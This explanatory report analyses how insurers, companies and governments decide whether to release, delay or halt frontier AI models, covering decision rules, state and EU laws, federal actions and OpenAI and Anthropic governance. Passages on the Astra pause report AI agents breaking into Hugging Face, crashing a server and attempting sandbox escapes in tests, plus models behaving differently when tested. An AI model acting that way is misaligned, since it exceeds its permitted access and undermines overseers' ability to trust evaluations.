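Analysts at RAND and elsewhere have developed methods for finding an option that works tolerably well across many models of the future. They test each option against each model, find the conditions under which it fails, change it to reduce those failures, and test it again.

For the release, this could mean offering the model only to vetted customers. Suppose a limited release would bring $4 billion in benefits and cut the chance of disaster by 95%. The expected results are:

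| Option | If the full-release risk is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Gain of $9.9 billion | Loss of $90 billion |
| Limited release | Gain of $4 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

One way to compare the options is by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available under the same estimate. The largest regret is $90 billion for a full release, $9.9 billion for holding back and $5.9 billion for a limited release. This rule favors the limited release because its largest regret is the smallest of the three. The limited release also has a positive expected value for any full-release risk below 8%.

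This rule's main advantage is that, unlike the others, it encourages people to look for a better option. But the result depends on which models the analysts include. If they added one in which a full release had a 1 in 2 chance of disaster, the limited release could lose $21 billion, and holding back would have the smallest maximum regret. They also have to justify the assumed 95% reduction, which may be as uncertain as the original risk.

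### The value of waiting

The company could also wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the lowest estimate is right and a 5% chance that the highest is. The average probability of disaster is then about 0.5%, and an immediate release has an expected value of $4.9 billion. Suppose also that a year of research would show which estimate is right, at a cost of $1 billion in delayed benefits. The company would then release the model only if the lowest estimate proved correct, and waiting would have an expected value of about $8.5 billion. The extra $3.6 billion is the option value of waiting. If the company learned nothing from the research, the delay would waste $1 billion.

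Waiting is valuable because some harm is irreversible. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall model files it has published, and withdrawing a model does not undo a disaster it has already caused.

#### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when:

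gain now > current rate of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if unable

As years pass without a disaster, the probability that one will ever happen falls, so more sectors should adopt the new technology. In the paper's example, the initial probability is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if one is going to happen, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

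In the model, adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the model assumes that damage increases with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Slower adoption is the right response to faster growth only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the new technology produces there; if the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

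These timetables depend on invented inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

#### Learning through use

Gans reverses that assumption. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use reveals it sooner. Let b be the benefit in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. If society can abandon AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worth:

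b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI after the first period has shown it to be safe. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Adoption is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 25% without learning, or below about 39% with it. But if adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only below about 15%, and a smaller trial may be better above that.

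Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses and misinformation, which society can notice and limit. His argument is weaker for a sudden $1 trillion disaster, because society would discover the harm only when the loss occurred. Limited use could still reveal warning signs, and evaluation awareness is one reason to think laboratory tests alone will miss some of them.

### What waiting costs

Sunstein points out that regulators often cannot calculate whether delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they are waiting for. Delay may itself lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If such AI could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, people now alive might rationally accept even a high chance of catastrophe. This conclusion depends on AI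 delivering those benefits and on counting only existing people, and Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves out other important considerations.

Rivals can also remove much of the value of waiting. In the example above, waiting is valuable because the company would cancel a dangerous release. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, the company gives up its profits by cancelling, and the public still faces much the same risk. The 2023 letter addressed this problem by calling for a verifiable pause by all the key developers, which governments would impose if necessary.

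But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and they may all release models that each would have preferred to delay. The argument also fails if the rival is months behind, since the developer could use those months to learn.

### Why insurers, boards and governments can differ

The three decision-makers could accept the same facts and still choose differently, because each counts different gains and losses.

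An insurer can limit its exposure by contract. If it offers the developer $100 million of cover for the disaster, its expected payment is between $10,000 and $10 million. A $12 million premium would exceed the expected payment even under the highest estimate, though a developer that believed the lowest estimate would probably refuse to pay it. The insurer can also decline the policy and use its capital elsewhere. Because it gives up little by declining, it comes closer than most decision-makers to meeting Rawls's second condition for maximin.

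A company's board compares the company's own gains and losses. Suppose the company would earn $3 billion of the $10 billion benefit and could lose at most its entire value of $50 billion. Its break-even probability would be 6%, compared with 1% for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same bias in their model, where firms adopt a technology too early because they count only part of the social damage. Limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, makes the bias worse. But a board can also be too cautious. If the company would earn only $300 million while customers received the rest of the benefit, its break-even probability would be 0.6%, which is lower than society's.

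A government has to count the benefits to customers as well as the $950 billion of damage that the company could not cover. Unlike an insurer, it cannot decline the risk or limit its losses by contract, so Weitzman's argument applies to it most directly. But it can require every developer in its territory to wait, which no single board can do.

If all three agreed that the chance of disaster was 3%, the insurer could sell its $100 million of cover for a little over $3 million plus expenses, and the board could expect to profit from the release. A government using cost-benefit analysis would still want to stop the release, because the expected loss to society would be $30 billion.

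## How governments set thresholds and prepare

To stop a dangerous release, a government needs the legal power to do so and a rule for when to use it. California, New York and Illinois have passed weaker laws that define how much harm counts as a catastrophe and require developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of one. The European Union's code of practice commits developers to hold back a model whose risk they judge unacceptable, but the EU does not define how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

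### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, supplied the wording for the other two state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives the definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

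- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
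- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would meet the first test, although press reports sometimes shorten that test to 50 deaths.

The law's list of conduct does not cover some very large losses. Suppose a faulty update to a popular model halts thousands of businesses and costs them $5 billion. The law would not class this danger as "catastrophic", because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, but a correlated loss of this size could ruin an insurer.

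The definition also excludes cyber attacks that people direct. An earlier draft covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the final text, an attack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The ransomware scenario that SaferAI's experts estimated, in which AI assists criminals, would therefore probably not qualify, however much damage it did.

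The law does not specify how likely a harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material." One developer could reasonably set the threshold at a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. For a $1 billion loss, the first would ignore expected losses of up to $10 million a year, and the second only up to $100,000. The definition also has no higher level for worse disasters, so a pandemic that killed millions would fall in the same category as an incident that injured 51 people.

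The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer falls into this category if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. The legislature accepted that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous, but left them to future laws.

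### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's. The compromise kept a few of New York's provisions. The current text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive reports and requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail". Public.Law's codified *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

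Illinois copied the definition too. It is also the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028 under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

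The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If one company's framework permits the release of a model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and another's forbids it, both companies could pass the audit by following their own frameworks.

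The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The code lists four systemic risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable. The code does not set a threshold for harm in deaths or dollars.

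Of the four regimes, only the EU code requires developers to estimate probability as well as severity, though they may answer in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that specialists do not agree on what it means.

| Rule | Level of harm | Probability | Model capability | Who judges |
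|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer sets thresholds | Developer |
| New York | Same | Same | Same | Developer, reporting to a state office |
| Illinois | Same | Same | Same | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance |
| EU code | No number | Developer must estimate it, but there is no fixed limit | Developer sets tiers | Developer, under the Commission's supervision |

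### Reporting is not stopping

The threshold at which a company must report a danger should usually be much lower than the threshold at which it must hold back or withdraw a model, because a needless report costs less than a needless halt. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion. If a halt costs $50 million and is certain to prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 5%. If a report costs $100,000 and gives officials a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%.

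The state laws mostly set thresholds for reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and foreign rules and finds four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These do not include a government power to halt a model. In New York and Illinois, the only outright ban on operating a frontier model applies to a large developer that has not filed a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. The ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

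A developer can still create a binding threshold for stopping by writing one into its framework, since all three states can fine a company that breaks its own rules. But the maximum fine in California is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it. A company also risks fewer fines if it promises less, and it can weaken its existing framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

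Legislators have tried to write stopping rules themselves. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the earlier version of the RAISE Act, contained a similar ban, enforceable by court injunction and by fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The word "unreasonable" would have let courts weigh a release's benefits against its danger, much as in a cost-benefit analysis, but it would have left developers less certain about which releases were banned. New York repealed that version when it adopted the language of California's later law.

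Under the EU code's stopping rule, a signatory undertakes to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The AI Act also allows the Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European officials have a power that the three states lack, but they have no common numerical threshold for using it.

### The halt of June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without any of these laws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* describes the order as creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Officials had until 1 August to decide how to identify the models it would cover and to arrange 30 days' early access. By its own terms, the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

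Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had never before used such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to access Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

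The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that this and other federal steps amount to a licensing system in practice. The episode is hard to reconcile with an order that had disclaimed licensing less than two weeks earlier. Export controls let officials act quickly on national security grounds, without proving that a set number of people would die. But a developer cannot design a model to stay below an unpublished limit, and an insurer cannot easily estimate how often such a halt will interrupt its customers' businesses.

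### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately offered members of Congress a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from one of three sources:

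- the creation or release of a biological weapon
- a cyber attack
- the model's escape from its developer's control

Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it, so the draft would rule out most halts like June's outside this process.

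On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts described the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

#### Whether it would act too late

The criticism that the draft would lead to action too late rests mainly on the word "imminent". If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, but a judge might well find that no harm was imminent. The same judge could stop a model that was almost certain to injure 51 people next week. The test therefore works worst for the rare, severe harms that account for most of the expected losses.

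Periodic evaluation delays the discovery of new dangers. If evaluators reviewed a model every six months, a danger that appeared at a random time would go unexamined for three months on average.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the proposal lax and its conditions for intervention narrow, and says that letting developers pay their evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

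Anthropic replied that these were sensible policies it had advocated since June. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would allow the government to "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would also require testing, openness and independent evaluation. This is a partial answer, because those duties would apply long before a danger became imminent. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which the draft is based, would also require developers to show how they had reduced the risks. But neither remark gives a reason for using imminence as the test for stopping a model.

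A better defence is that officials could abuse a power to halt models on weak evidence, and a judge would make them justify using it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection after June, but a competitor that had displeased the government would have the same interest.

CFO Dive reports that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be faster than having to persuade a judge first, but the department would still have to wait until the danger was imminent. A law could instead allow a temporary restriction when a severe harm was plausible, and require stronger evidence to extend it.

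### The White House accord

While Congress considers these bills, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments that AI companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to systems more capable than people.

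Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This timetable puts auditors in place a month before they have common standards to audit against. It also begins a year before the Illinois audits, so it could give developers and auditors practice. The deadlines do not specify an acceptable chance of disaster or a capability at which a company must stop. An internal safety team could set such limits, but its influence would depend on whether company leaders let it delay a release.

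### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

The public history of the numbers looks much more like bargaining and copying than risk analysis.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, earlier RAISE text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California, final law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
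| New York and Illinois, current texts | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| AEGIS draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047's harm thresholds were $500 million in damage and "mass casualties", which it did not quantify. By July 2025 its successor's thresholds were $1 billion and 100 people, and by September the number of people had been reduced to 50. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the reduction from 100 people to 50, which widened the bill's scope while nearly all the other changes narrowed it.

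Other drafters then reused California's figures. New York adopted them in its compromise with the governor, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows California's language. Copying is practical because a developer can prepare one assessment for several governments. But because of this copying, the appearance of the same number in four texts does not show that four groups of drafters independently judged it to be right.

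A rough check suggests the casualty and dollar thresholds are compatible. American agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at about $13 million when assessing regulations. At that value, $1 billion corresponds to about 77 deaths, between the draft's threshold of 100 and the final 50. This supports the ratio between deaths and dollars, but not the choice of $1 billion over $100 million or $10 billion. The check also treats every casualty as a death, whereas the law counts serious injuries equally.

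Private insurers can readily absorb a $1 billion loss. A legislature might still sensibly set a reporting threshold that low, to learn of dangers well before they threaten the whole economy.

Lawmakers negotiated the casualty threshold but left developers to judge the probability of a disaster, which probably matters more than the exact number of casualties. If large disasters follow a power law with an exponent of 1, halving the threshold from 100 people to 50 doubles the number of events that qualify, but specialists' estimates of the chance of a disaster can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

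California's governor vetoed SB 1047 partly because it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not of its harm thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. In New York and Illinois, officials may recommend changes to any part of the law in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. Those reports could propose a limit on the probability of severe harm if officials had estimates they trusted.

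### Preparing for attacks after Mythos

Governments can also prepare for harm without deciding whether to allow a model. In April 2026, after Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chair, met bank heads at the Treasury. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that the model's cybersecurity risks prompted the meeting, and that Bessent said the department had worked on safety "nonstop" since the model's release.

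The officials were responding to a capability. They could see that attackers might soon have similar tools and that a meeting cost almost nothing compared with a banking crisis, even if they disagreed on the chance of a successful attack on a bank. Expensive steps, such as replacing old software at thousands of banks, are harder to justify without an estimate of that chance.

#### Gold Eagle

The Treasury has since formalized this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it oversees with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gold Eagle coordinates efforts to scan software for weaknesses, confirm that they are real and distribute the fixes. Bessent said that the Treasury's mandate is the financial sector, but that it tries to share what it learns with other industries.

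Gold Eagle's value depends more on whether defenders get to flaws before attackers do than on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that an attacker is equally likely to find a given flaw on any day.

| Attacker's average time to find a flaw | Chance of discovery before a fix that takes 10 days | Chance before a fix that takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
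| 30 days | 28% | 15% |
| 10 days | 63% | 39% |

Halving the repair time helps in both cases, so officials can justify it without knowing how quickly AI will speed up attackers. But if AI cuts the attacker's time from 30 days to 10, defenders who fix flaws in 5 days will still be worse off than they were before with 10-day fixes. To keep the original 28%, they would have to fix flaws three times as fast as they did with 10-day fixes.

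The clearinghouse depends on defenders finding the important flaws first and on organisations installing the fixes. Bessent praised the resilience of the "largest banks", which leaves open how well smaller ones would cope. Central coordination also creates risks. A list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief, and a faulty fix sent to many banks at once could cause correlated failures, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

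#### The UK's National Risk Register

Britain's National Risk Register is a public version of the government's assessment of emergencies such as pandemics, floods and cyber attacks. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. They score its impact from 1 to 5, using measures such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services. Unlike the American measures, the register also gives each risk a likelihood, scored from 1 to 5.

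The likelihood bands in the 2025 edition are:

| Score | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials score accidents and natural hazards over a five-year period and deliberate attacks over two years. For attacks, they consider what hostile groups want to do, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. AI could quickly change what these groups can do, so a score might be out of date well before the two years end.

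The scores help officials compare very different emergencies, but they are coarse at the extremes. The lowest likelihood score covers any chance below 0.2% over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, so an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 receives the same score as one with a chance of 1 in a million. The highest impact score has no upper limit, so it does not distinguish a very bad disaster from one many times worse.

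A risk register that leaves out unlikely variations of a scenario can also leave out much of the expected loss. In a hypothetical example, a power failure costing £20 billion has a 2% chance of happening within five years, and a worse one costing £5 trillion has a 0.02% chance. The expected losses are £400 million and £1 billion. A register that described only the first would help planners decide how many generators hospitals need, but it would be a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing the second.

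AI is hard to fit into this system. The 2023 register listed it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make other emergencies more likely or more severe, instead of scoring an AI disaster as a single event. This suits emergency planners, because a blackout requires much the same response whether or not AI caused it. It is less useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety, because the danger from AI is spread across the entries for cyber attacks, biological attacks and infrastructure failures.

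In its *Module 1* report (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on single scenarios. The government had long ranked a pandemic among its gravest risks, but it planned mainly for influenza, and more for coping with the deaths than for preventing the spread. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of emergency. For AI, that could mean planning for cloud outages lasting a day, a week and a month, and estimating the likelihood of each.

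## How company boards decide whether to release, delay or stop

The American state laws and the EU code leave each developer to judge its own risks, so a few people inside the company usually decide whether to release a frontier model. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally makes the decision, and a separate body with a duty to the public has some power to object. OpenAI's body can halt a release, whereas Anthropic's usually hears about the decision afterwards.

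### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial arm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and appoints all of its directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a decision about a powerful model passes through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, assesses the danger and recommends safeguards.
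2. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).
3. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees the decision and can overrule it.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. The company may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The word "sufficiently" leaves the advisory group and Altman to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

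The committee's powers come mainly from a bargain over OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted these conditions, among others:

- The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
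- On those matters, the commercial board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial board but may attend all its meetings.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority.

The rule about the mission should change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier release example, counting everyone's gains and losses, not just the company's, would lower the board's break-even probability from 6% to 1%. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a risky release serves that mission.

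The committee's remit also includes harms short of catastrophe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that it covers the "entire swath" of safety and security issues. These range from help with weapons to chatbots that damage users' mental health.

#### Whether the committee is independent enough

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, doubts that the committee has the means for such a role. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its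 right of approval, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

Until September 2026, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. These directors had to set aside shareholders' interests when discussing safety but consider them when discussing almost anything else. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, appears to meet this condition. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

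#### Christiano's estimate of the danger

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), who joined the committee, puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. Christiano also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

The two figures imply that the danger is growing. If the first year passes safely, the chance over the next two years is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year. A year without a disaster would therefore not reassure someone who held these beliefs. Christiano describes the numbers as subjective and does not claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

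The 4% covers the whole industry, so a committee member still has to judge how much a release or a delay would change it. Suppose a three-month delay lowered the one-year risk from 4% to 3.9%, and a loss of control would kill half of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would prevent 4 million expected deaths, which would outweigh any plausible commercial loss. But it might achieve almost nothing if rivals would soon release equally dangerous systems. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a release or a delay would change the risk, so two members who agreed on the 4% could still vote in opposite ways.

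### Whether a board has ever stopped a model

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for more information had delayed a model without a formal demand. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back.

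This testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. It is much weaker evidence that the committee could stop a valuable product for months, because the quoted passages omit which models were delayed, why, and for how long. The length matters because a company that accepts a one-week delay might still fight a six-month one.

The other well-documented delays came from management. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that users could download and run themselves, because the team needed more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark pointing out that the company could not withdraw such a model once it was released. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is also publicly known as a company decision, not a board intervention.

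OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. The episode is still relevant to safety because it showed that directors may be unable to use a legal power if staff and investors side with the chief executive. A board could probably delay a model more easily, since that doesn't require anyone to lose a job.

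#### The Astra pause

OpenAI's largest known safety delay came in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

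On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its new safeguards good enough for release. It has since released the model.

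The pause is evidence that a threshold written in advance can slow a company down at real cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A company that spent $1 billion on computing for that use would pay about $200 million more.

The threshold triggered a delay but did not specify when the delay should end. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model became Critical, and had not done so. The company therefore designed the safeguards while the model was on hold, and then judged them itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

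The published test results do not settle whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance of getting Astra to help at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including software that screens requests and monitors accounts, so the true chance should be lower. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This second result gives a board only limited reassurance, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

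Neither of OpenAI's posts about the pause mentions a decision by the Safety and Security Committee. The company has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but what members heard beforehand is not publicly known. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking evaluations.

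A committee of part-time directors could not have responded to each of these events as it happened. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A board is better suited to approving a rule like this in advance and checking later whether staff followed it.

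The committee also depends on the people who assess the models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

#### Which promises the law can enforce

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

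California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, that framework omits the promise to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. If that is correct, California could not have fined OpenAI for breaking the promise under which it slowed Astra. This is an example of how the state laws give companies an incentive to promise less in the document that regulators enforce.

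### How a decision moves through Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's board a smaller part in ordinary decisions. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, only after making it.

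Anthropic does not write a full Risk Report for each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but its policy does not require the board to approve that analysis.

#### When the board and the trust must approve

As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a company's own models add little to a danger that other developers' models would create anyway.

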